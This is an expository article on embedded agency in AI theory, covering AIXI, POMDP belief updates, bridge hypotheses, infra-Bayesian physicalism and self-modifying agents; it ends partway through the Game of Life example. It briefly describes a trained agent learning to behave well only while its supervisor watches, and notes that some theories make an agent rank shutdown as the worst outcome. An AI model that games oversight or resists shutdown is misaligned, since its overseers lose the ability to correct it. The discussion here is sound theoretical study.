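# How AI Agents Model Themselves as Part of Their Environment

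## Agents, environments and models of the world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information, chooses actions and does better or worse by some measure. To choose well, it needs a model of the world that predicts the results of each action. Most theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world, and the model covers only what is outside the agent. But animals, people and robots are physical parts of the world they act on, which can damage them, copy them or change the way they think. Researchers on embedded agency try to work out how such an agent could model a world that includes itself and act on that model.

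Most of the field's notation comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn to collect reward. Theorists use the same basic concepts whether or not they include the agent in its own model.

### Acting for reward

An agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability of each next action after any history, π(a | h). An environment ν gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action, ν(e | h, a). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states these definitions compactly. They are general enough that a percept may depend on something the agent did a thousand steps earlier.

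Consider a machine with a lever. At each step the agent either waits or pulls. Waiting pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays 0. The first pull pays 1 for certain but breaks the machine, which then pays 0 for ever, whatever the agent does. (There is nothing to observe except the reward.) Suppose the agent's policy is to wait with probability 0.75 at every step. The history "wait, 1, wait, 0" then has probability

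0.75 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.135.

The factors of 0.75 come from the policy, and 0.6 and 0.4 come from the environment. The probability of any history splits in this way into a part from the agent and a part from the environment, and much of the theory of embedded agents depends on whether an agent may assume this split.

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, the value is

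V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and the factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.5. Waiting for ever is worth 0.6. Pulling at once is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and waiting once before pulling is worth 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55, so a patient agent leaves the lever alone. With γ = 0.2 the order reverses, since an immediate pull is now worth 0.8. A related quantity, the action-value Q(h, a), is the value of taking action a now and following a given policy afterwards.

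### Hidden states

An agent often cannot tell from its percepts what state the world is in. A hidden state is a variable that affects what happens next but cannot be observed directly by the agent. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

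The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives each hidden state a probability. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule yields the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there; the other squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. At the start, the agent gives squares 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each. It then moves east and does not see the goal.

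The agent updates its belief in two stages. It first works out where the move could have taken it: square 1 with probability 0.067 (by a failed move from square 1 or 2), square 2 with 0.3, square 3 (the goal) with 0.333, and square 4 with 0.3. It then looks, and not seeing the goal rules out square 3. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

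The belief state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can discard the history and plan using only its beliefs. Planning then includes predicting how those beliefs will change. In another example from the paper, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a reward of 10. Listening has a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening a door at even odds has an expected reward of −45. After one report, the expected reward is still −6.5, but two reports that agree raise the agent's confidence to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one door has been indicated two more times than the other. Listening is useful only because it changes the agent's own belief, since it has no effect on the tiger.

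These models already include something about the agent, since the hidden state in the corridor is the agent's own position. But the states don't include its policy, and T takes the action as an input from outside. The method also assumes that the agent starts with a correct and complete model.

### Learning which environment is the real one

An agent without such a model can spread its belief over many candidate environments. A Bayesian mixture ξ predicts the next percept by averaging the candidates' predictions, each with its current weight w:

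ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

When the percept arrives, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), so a candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start their own theory from this form in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The agent's action a appears only to the right of the bar, as a given, so choosing to pull a lever changes none of the weights until the machine responds.

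Suppose the agent does not know whether its machine is fragile, as described above, or sturdy, in which case every pull pays 1. It gives "fragile" a weight of 0.9 and "sturdy" a weight of 0.1. Neither waiting before the first pull nor making that pull changes the weights, because both hypotheses predict the same results from waiting and a payment of 1 from the first pull. Their predictions differ only after that, when a fragile machine has stopped paying and a sturdy one has not. If the agent now pulls again, the mixture gives a payment a probability of 0.1, and if the payment comes, the weight of "sturdy" rises to 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1.

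In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which dates from the 1960s, the initial weights come from a simplicity prior. Each hypothesis ν receives the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight, and every hypothesis that a program can express starts with a weight above zero.

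Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined this prior with the theory of sequential decisions in 2000. The result was AIXI, an ideal agent whose mixture ξ ranges over all computable environments. After history h, AIXI takes the action a with the highest value of

Q*(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) r + γ · maxₐ′ Q*(hae, a′)].

Here r is the reward contained in percept e, and hae is the history extended by one step. The value of an action is an average over every percept that might follow, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The quantity averaged is the percept's reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, which requires the same calculation one step further on, without end. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the learning as elimination. If each environment is a deterministic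 program, AIXI drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the history. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so theorists use AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour and compare it with agents that someone could build.

Whether a mixture learns the truth depends on what it contains. It has a grain of truth if the process that really generates the history has positive prior probability. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace the condition to work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993 on players who learn each other's strategies in repeated games. If μ is the true environment and π the agent's policy, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins from 1962 then guarantees that

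D(ξ^π, μ^π | h) → 0 with probability 1 as the history grows.

D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to any event, including events that stretch over the whole future. The result does not require the environment to be stable or repetitive. Meulemans and his co-authors also note that the prior limits the total prediction loss, which has an upper bound proportional to log(1/w(μ)). Under the simplicity prior that logarithm is K(μ), so an agent can learn a simple environment with little total loss.

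The theorem covers predictions along the path that the agent's own policy produces, and accurate predictions there do not ensure good actions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that an agent may avoid a risky action forever and so never discover that it was safe. In the lever machine, with γ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 on "sturdy", pulling is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, against 0.6 for waiting. The agent therefore waits, and because waiting teaches it nothing about the lever, it keeps waiting. If the machine is sturdy, the agent's mixture has a grain of truth and its predictions about waiting are exactly right, but it collects 0.6 when it could have had 1.

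Meeting the condition at all becomes hard once the world contains the agent itself, or others that reason as it does.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its world and an agent inside it. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

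Emmy is part of the environment she acts on, so it isn't a function she can feed inputs into from outside. Her choice of action is also a fact about that environment. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks what the other actions would have led to.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and use AIXI as a formal model of them. Other writers call such agents "decoupled" or "Cartesian". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) attribute AIXI's dualism to its belief that its policy stays fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. An embedded agent such as Emmy differs from AIXI in four ways, each of which concerns a specific part of the formalism above.

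Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. In the formulas, the agent and the world affect each other only through actions and percepts, but someone could open Emmy's casing and edit her memory without sending her a percept. She is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about it, let alone the infinitely many in AIXI's mixture. She can reason about herself and improve herself, whereas AIXI's mixture has no term for the algorithm that chooses its actions or for changes to that algorithm. Finally, she is made of the same kind of parts as the world around her, unlike AIXI, which is uncomputable while every environment it considers is computable.

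Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four marks as separate problems. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and if two copies always act alike, it is unclear where either one's output channel ends. Dualistic agents fail in specific ways in such worlds. These points do not settle what an agent's model of itself should contain.

### Three meanings of "self-model"

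Writers on embedded agency use the word "self-model" for at least three different things.

One kind of self-model is a prediction of one's own actions, and Meulemans and his colleagues use the term in this sense. Their agents form a mixture over "universes", which are hypotheses that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The self-model is the part of the mixture that predicts the next action. For the agent at the lever machine, it might be "I will wait with probability 0.75". *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks of predicting observations from actions, predicting actions from observations, and predicting the joint stream of both. The models for these tasks can differ enormously in size. In the paper's example, a controller with three memory states acts on an environment with a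 single hidden bit. Models of the controller and of the joint stream each need finitely many states, but a model that predicts the environment under every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many.

"Self-model" can also mean a description of an agent's own code and hardware. Hutter has this meaning in mind when he suggests that self-awareness, in a technical sense, may require only that an agent use a model of itself "including aspects of its own algorithm". He leaves open whether AIXI qualifies. Describing an agent's code and hardware is different from predicting its actions. Two programs can choose the same action after every history even if one takes a second and the other a week, so a perfect forecast of behaviour may contain nothing about speed, memory or battery. An agent can also have its complete source code and still not know what it will do, because working that out takes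 computation it has not yet done. Size is also an obstacle, because according to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

In the remaining sense, a self-model is a statement of where in the world the agent is. The corridor agent has only this kind of self-model, since it tracks its own square but has no forecast of its moves and no description of its program. Its designer also gave it the observation function, which specifies what it observes in each square. An embedded agent may have to work out for itself how its observations relate to the world. It then needs a bridge hypothesis (MIRI's term is "bridging hypothesis"), which is a claim about which physical events in the world model are the agent's own observations. For example, two identical robots in a warehouse might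 each have a correct and fully detailed physical description of the building. The description gives the position of both robots, but neither can tell from it which of the two cameras is its own. Knowing its own code would not help, because both robots run the same program.

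## Agents that treat themselves as outside the world

Unlike the two warehouse robots, AIXI doesn't need to work out which camera is its own, because its hypotheses predict percepts directly. For the same reason, it cannot describe what happens to it when someone smashes the computer behind the camera (with an anvil, in the usual example).

### The anvil

Suppose that engineers install a good approximation of AIXI in a robot. An anvil hangs over the case that holds the robot's computer, and one of the robot's possible actions is to cut the rope. A person can see at once that cutting the rope would put an end to the robot's choices. AIXI's calculation goes differently:

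1. Every hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a program that receives actions and returns percepts. The program may simulate a whole planet, including a robot with a computer inside it, but it affects the agent only through the next percept.
2. The rule that chooses AIXI's actions is not part of any of these programs, and the formula for Q* applies that rule at every future step.
3. AIXI can therefore predict that the camera will go black or that the arm will stop moving. It cannot predict that it will cease to choose, or that it will choose by a different rule.
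4. The anvil has never fallen before, so AIXI's history contains no direct evidence about the percepts that would follow.
5. AIXI must rely on its prior and on whatever it can infer from other experiences. If these give enough weight to programs in which something good follows, it cuts the rope.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) suggests what such programs might look like. An agent that has spent its life in a laboratory may expect to go on seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed grit on its camera lens may expect a better view once the lens is gone. Suppose that leaving the rope alone gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and that after the anvil falls the reward is either always 0 ("blackout") or always 1 ("clear view"). If AIXI gives "clear view" a weight of p, cutting the rope has an expected reward of p per step, so AIXI cuts it whenever p is above 0.6. The argument does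 not show that p would be that high, so it does not prove that AIXI would destroy itself.

The claim that AIXI has no hypothesis about its own end also needs a qualification. AIXI's environments are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1, because a program may stop producing percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the shortfall is naturally read as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If the percepts that might follow the cutting of the rope have a total probability of 0.3, the estimate is 0.7, and that 0.7 contributes nothing to the value of cutting it. With rewards between 0 and 1, an end to the percepts is therefore as bad as the worst possible life. (If the designer had put all rewards between −1 and 0, the same arithmetic would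 make it the best possible outcome.)

So AIXI can expect its percepts to end, but it has no hypothesis that connects this ending with damage to the machinery that makes its choices. The shortfall also does not cover injuries that alter its choices without stopping them. AIXI's estimate of the chance that its percepts will end also falls as it receives more of them. For example, if one program is harmless and another ends the percepts with probability 0.2 at every step, then after ten more percepts the dangerous program's weight relative to the harmless one falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of what it was.

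### Learning to be careful

Defenders of AIXI reply that an agent can avoid anvils without understanding death. Commenting on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), V_V pointed out that a dualistic agent can take "destroys me" to mean that the world enters a state in which the agent can never again get much reward. AIXI's mixture contains many programs that model such worlds, including some in which its actions stop having any effect. Bensinger conceded the point. The remaining question is how the agent comes to give those programs a high weight before it is destroyed.

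*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI who proposes training it to avoid destroying itself. A supervisor lowers the reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or walks towards a volcano. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after encountering eight deadly things that lower the reward more as the robot gets closer, it should predict the same of a ninth.

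Bensinger answers that AIXI would be learning about the supervisor. AIXI may correctly predict that it won't be punished for dangers the supervisor fails to notice. It may also learn that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and then test the cliff edge after the supervisor has gone home. Some injuries would also defeat the training by erasing the memory of the punishment. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, so its trainers can't just teach it to avoid cliffs.

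Some of these difficulties have nothing to do with dualism. V_V distinguished learning in a world where one mistake can be final from planning when actions may modify the agent. The first problem affects every learner, and V_V doubted that it has a general solution. The agent needs supervision or suitable prior knowledge. People can't learn about their own deaths by trial and error either, but they see others die and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can predict the deaths of the people around it as well as anyone can, but it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of thing as they are.

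In a more exact version of the defence, the engineers tamper gently with the robot's computer before the robot encounters an anvil. For example, electrodes might reverse the robot's commands whenever they are switched on, while the robot can see its own arm. AIXI's definition does not specify how the agent should treat past actions that it would not have chosen. The agent can either accept its record of actions as accurate, or ignore the record and use its percepts to recompute what it would have chosen at each step.

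Suppose the robot calculates the choices left, left, right, left. The electrodes are on at steps 2 and 4, so the actions that reach the arm, and the robot's record, are left, right, right, right. An agent that trusts the record finds that the arm moved as commanded every time, while one that recomputes its choices finds two mismatches, both with the electrodes on. If the arm otherwise misfires one time in ten, these movements have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081. If the electrodes reverse commands, the probability is 1, so the odds in favor of that hypothesis rise by a factor of about 123. After enough such experiments, the agent can infer that crushing the computer would permanently interfere with its commands. It still treats its choices as coming from outside the world, but it has learned that they reach the arm through fragile equipment.

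However, no safe experiment can test what happens when the anvil falls. One hypothesis is that damage always interferes. Another is that damage interferes until the computer is completely destroyed, after which the reward is 1 forever. Both make the same predictions about every experiment that leaves the computer running, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. Bensinger mentions people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind and yet believe that death frees it. Under the simplicity prior, the relative weights depend on how much longer the exception makes the program. If it adds five bits, the second hypothesis has 1/32 of the weight of the first, and p is about 0.03 (ignoring all other hypotheses). An agent that earns 0.6 by waiting will therefore leave the rope alone, but one that can only get 0.02 by waiting will cut it.

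Learned caution may thus be enough for an agent that is doing well, provided that exceptions of this kind take many bits to describe. Caution is less useful when the robot has to judge upgrades to itself. A faster processor or a better search method would improve its future choices, but Q* is calculated as if every future choice will already be the best one, so the upgrade appears to have no value. Trainers could reward the robot for changes that look like improvements, but it would then be pursuing their approval and could not work out for itself which changes would help. Bensinger told V_V that the aim is for an agent to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its computations, not only when it will die.

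### Naturalized induction

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world in which the learner's own computation is a physical process like any other. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) compares it with Solomonoff's original induction problem, which is precisely defined. In Solomonoff's problem, a predictor faces every environment that a program can express, with simpler environments given more weight. The less probability the predictor assigned to each bit that arrived, the more points it loses.

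None of this is easy to apply to a predictor that is part of the environment. It would be strange to score the predictor against all programs, since almost none of them contain it. Scoring it against only those that do requires a definition of what it means for a program to contain, or "embed", an algorithm, and researchers have struggled to find one. It is also unclear how to score a predictor that can act on what it predicts. Soares asks whether it should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Finally, a simplicity prior would have to rank possible realities, and Soares warns against assuming that we can learn what those are from present-day physics.

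A limited version of Solomonoff's predictor, which considers only short programs that run for at most t steps between observations, has the same problem. It must run for more than t steps to work through all these programs. Any universe that computes the predictor must also run for more than t steps, so it is missing from the predictor's list. Soares concludes that such a predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. AIXI, which has unlimited resources, has a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when two AIXI agents meet, each agent's true environment is uncomputable and therefore outside the mixture of environments it considers.

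Soares also describes a game that no dualistic environment can reproduce. In the Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, which takes a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If two robots both perform X, one with an efficient processor that stays cool and one with a processor that overheats, the cool robot gets ten prizes and the hot one gets none. In the dualistic formalism, the percept depends on the history and the action, ν(e | h, a). These are the same for both robots, so the formalism can't account for the heat each robot gives off while computing.

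### Cai and the colours

The warehouse robots needed a bridge hypothesis to pick out their own cameras. An agent that already knows where it is needs one too, as Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) shows with a toy agent called Cai, whose whole experience consists of patches of cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y). So far it has seen

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it wants to predict the next four letters.

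Cai supposes that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles, each of which is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed local laws. It takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, touching the tiles to its south, west, north and east. If it knew the laws and the present state of every tile, it could work out that the southern tile will be black at the next step. But its data are groups of four letters representing colours such as cyan, which does not appear in the laws. To predict its data, Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis that the four letters in each group describe the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order, and that it sees black as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta.

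Cai's colour data fits more than one combination of physics and bridge. All the cyan comes from the south, except for one patch from the north in the third group. Hypothesis A keeps the plain colour code and explains the odd patch by physics. Under its laws, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and further rules govern black tiles. Hypothesis B has only the swapping rule as its physics and explains the odd patch by perception, with grey tiles to the north looking black. The two hypotheses make different predictions about what Cai will see next.

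Which of them Cai should favor depends on how it measures simplicity. Suppose the physics of A takes 40 bits to write down and its bridge takes 10, while B needs 25 bits for its physics and 18 for its bridge. If Cai adds the two lengths, A comes to 50 bits and B to 43, so B starts with 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of A. If each bit of the bridge counts double, the totals are 60 and 61, and A starts with twice the weight of B.

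*Building Phenomenological Bridges* doesn't specify how to weigh the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics, but it describes what goes wrong at the extremes. If complexity in the bridge isn't penalized, Cai can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked to some elaborate experience. If the bridge has to be as simple as possible, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations. Adding the description lengths of the physics and the bridge avoids both extremes. Solomonoff's method does this by default, since a program that outputs colours has to contain both.

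Bensinger wants agents to treat bridge hypotheses as revisable beliefs, because designers don't know exactly how an agent's percepts arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change. A bridge can also connect a sense of how much memory is in use to the state of the memory chips, or a decision to the movement of a motor. *Bridge Collapse* applies this to the anvil by suggesting that Cai's bridge might include the claim that it has colour experiences only while its own tiles work. Cai can then infer from its model of falling anvils that these experiences will stop if an anvil crushes the tiles. It can learn about the connection by studying its hardware or other agents built in the same way.

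### Which computations the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy explains a problem with adding a bridge to the physics. The laws of physics may be short, but the bridge has to translate quantum fields into the pixels of one particular camera, which is extremely complicated. The true hypothesis is therefore complex, even though the agent starts by assuming that simple hypotheses are likely.

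Kosoy illustrates the harm with a towel thrown over the agent's camera. A dualistic agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, and then one of the constants of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, but "all the pixels are black" is a very short description in the agent's terms. If it adds ten bits, the hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. A description in terms of particles would have to specify one camera among all the objects in the universe, so the hypothesis would have negligible weight. The hypothesis that total destruction brings endless reward is also short in the agent's terms, because the agent can describe the moment of destruction as when its camera goes dark.

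Kosoy and Alexander Appel published their alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, and the agent locates itself in the universe by looking for its own source code.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds that the agent cannot describe completely. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 for heads is then worth 0.3 to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays 1 for tails, so it would rather have 0.4 for certain than either ticket. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least as high as it calculated.

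In the "physicalism" part, each hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of programs. For example, an agent may be sure that a screen will show the number a program outputs without knowing what that number will be. According to Kosoy, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. She and Appel use an operation they call the bridge transform to extract this information from a hypothesis.

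A program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp may be connected to it. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 1, and otherwise it is red. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for green and 0.1 for red, so the total variation distance between them is 1 - 0.3 = 0.7, and the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, it would provide no evidence that the universe runs the program.

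An agent's source code is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action, and a program can obtain its own code by a standard trick called quining. Kosoy imagines an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two possible outputs of its code after seeing a red room, such as "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between these two cases, the universe is running the agent's code with a red room as input, which is how Kosoy defines the agent seeing a red room. This test replaces a bridge hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need a separate table that matches tiles to colours.

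The anvil presents no special problem for such an agent. Once the anvil has destroyed the computer, nothing in the world depends on what its program would have chosen next, so the hypothesis no longer implies that the program receives any input. The agent can therefore represent its own destruction as a physical event, without having to predict any percepts afterwards.

Under this theory, each of the identical robots in the warehouse can find the place where its program receives the input it has actually received, provided their cameras show different things. If the cameras show exactly the same thing, there is no further fact about which robot it is. Kosoy accepts this surprising consequence and holds that the number of copies of an agent with the same history is not well defined. She asks whether two servers in one room would count as two copies, and whether a single computer that calculates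 every byte twice to guard against errors would also count as two.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed look at the physics might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Combined with the rule of judging by the worst case, this strictly limits what the agent can want.

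Suppose an agent doesn't want a certain program to run, perhaps because the program simulates someone in pain. It assigns a loss of 5 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. Since the agent can never rule out that the program is running, the worst case is a loss of 5 whatever it does, so its dislike of the program doesn't affect its choices. Preferences can guide such an agent only if they obey the monotonicity principle, under which the loss must not increase if the universe runs more computations and nothing else changes.

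An agent might care only about its own experiences, which can be of a red room or a green one. Four outcomes are then possible: it has neither experience, only the red, only the green, or both (in different branches of its history). The principle requires "neither" to be at least as bad as each of the others, and "both" to be at least as good. Suppose the green room is a torture chamber. If the agent assigns only the green room a loss of 9 and only the red room a loss of 1, "neither" must have a loss of at least 9 and "both" a loss of at most 1. The agent therefore cannot prefer never existing to being tortured, and the torture cannot increase its loss if it also sees the red room in another branch.

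In infra-Bayesian physicalism, no outcome is worse than death for a selfish agent, which is a problem if its owners may need to switch it off. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. Critics find this hard to accept because people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and their preferences don't seem confused. AIXI's reward scale also makes an end to percepts the worst outcome, but its designer can reverse that by changing the scale. The ranking in infra-Bayesian physicalism follows from how the theory decides which programs are running.

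A defender of the theory could modify the bridge transform so that it counts only the programs that the universe definitely runs. The agent could then dislike a computation and act on that dislike. But the original design was meant to ensure that a more detailed description of the physics always narrows the agent's uncertainty, and the modified version would lose that guarantee. Another defence is that no agent can be certain that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to torture gives some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps humans are not physicalists of this kind, because they evolved to think of their own minds as separate from the rest of nature. In that case the theory could be right about some ideal agent without describing what people want.

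## Agents stored in and computed by their environment

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from a description of the universe, in which the agent must find its own program. In the earlier paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) instead made the agent's program part of the world's state from the start, where the rest of the world can overwrite it. They asked which program would be best to write there.

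The first step, space embedding, stores the agent's code and memory in the environment but leaves the computing to an outside machine. The second step, space-time embedding, has the environment do the computing as well.

### A policy that the world can rewrite

The construction begins with an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, its policy outputs an action and the policy the agent will use next, within fixed limits on time and memory. The environment receives only the action, so the agent alone determines its next policy.

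Under space embedding, the agent's current policy π only proposes a successor p, and the environment returns n, the policy the agent will actually have at the next step. Often n will be the same as p, but it may differ because an engineer has installed an update or a falling anvil has scrambled the agent's memory. Actions and percepts no longer need separate channels. To move its arm, the agent writes a command into p, where the environment can read it, and the environment delivers a camera image by writing it into n.

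The value of a policy after history h is

V(π, h) = Σₚ π(p) · Σₙ ρ(n | h, π, p) · [γₜ u(h′) + V(n, h′)].

Here π(p) is the probability that the policy proposes p, and ρ(n | h, π, p) is the probability that the environment then returns n. Since nobody knows the true environment, Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a Bayesian mixture over computable worlds, biased by whatever the designers know about ours. The history h consists of all earlier policies and proposals, and h′ is h extended by the present step. The utility u(h′) is a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the reward. The weight of step t is γₜ, and the weights of all steps sum to 1. The last term, V(n, h′), is the value of continuing with whatever policy the environment returned. This term is the main difference from AIXI, which assumes that it will make every later choice by the same rule.

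Suppose the weights on successive steps are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. A plain program gets a utility of 1 at each step and always proposes an exact copy of itself. The environment returns the copy intact with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns garbage, which gets 0 from then on. The program's value v satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v), so v is about 0.82. A guarded program uses some of its effort to protect its memory, so it gets only 0.9 per step but comes back intact with probability 0.99. Its value satisfies v = 0.99 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × v), so v is about 0.88. An evaluator who assumed that policies never change would score the two programs at 1 and 0.9 and pick the plain one.

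An agent of this kind can in principle predict changes to its own source code, for example that humans will give it new sensors or a more efficient program. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can't, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. (Outsiders could offer a Gödel machine new code with a proof attached, but that covers only the changes it accepts.)

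### An environment with a grudge

An environment that can read the agent's code can also discriminate against it. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no agent is as good as every other agent in all environments. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any agent π, there is an environment that inspects the agent's initial code and pays 0 at every step if it finds π, and 1 at every step if it finds anything else.
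2. In that environment π earns 0 for ever and every other agent earns 1, so π is not as good as the others there.

A dualistic environment cannot do this, just as it cannot distinguish between the hot and cool robots in Soares's game. The result still allows an agent to be best on average, which is how Orseau and Ring define their optimal agent. If the hostile environment has a weight of 0.001 in ρ, it can lower π's value by at most 0.001.

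### Letting the world do the computing

A space-embedded agent still does its thinking outside the world. An unlimited machine works out the proposal instantly, however much computation that takes. A real robot has no more computing power than its surroundings supply, so in their second step Orseau and Ring let ρ determine the proposal too. The two sums in the formula then describe successive events in the same environment, and they merge into one:

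V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. The optimal agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among all programs of at most l bits.

Only a sequence of agent states is left. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing happens between one state and the next. It still needs the length limit l, because a designer who knows nothing yet about the environment might do best with an infinitely long program. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to π₁, so later states can be longer.

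The agent makes no decisions in this formula. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every step, but here the only maximum is over initial programs, and the environment's dynamics settle everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only genuine choice belongs to the people who write π₁. (They are part of the environment too, so even their choice follows from how the world began.)

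The definition also avoids a problem of self-reference. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself affects the world, so the agent seems to need to predict its own predictions. Orseau and Ring rank programs only by their results, so the best program may contain a detailed self-model or none at all, depending on which gives better results in its environment.

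### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life. Life is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells containing π₁, and the cells around it may be in any state. A pattern somewhere in the square serves as the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 otherwise.

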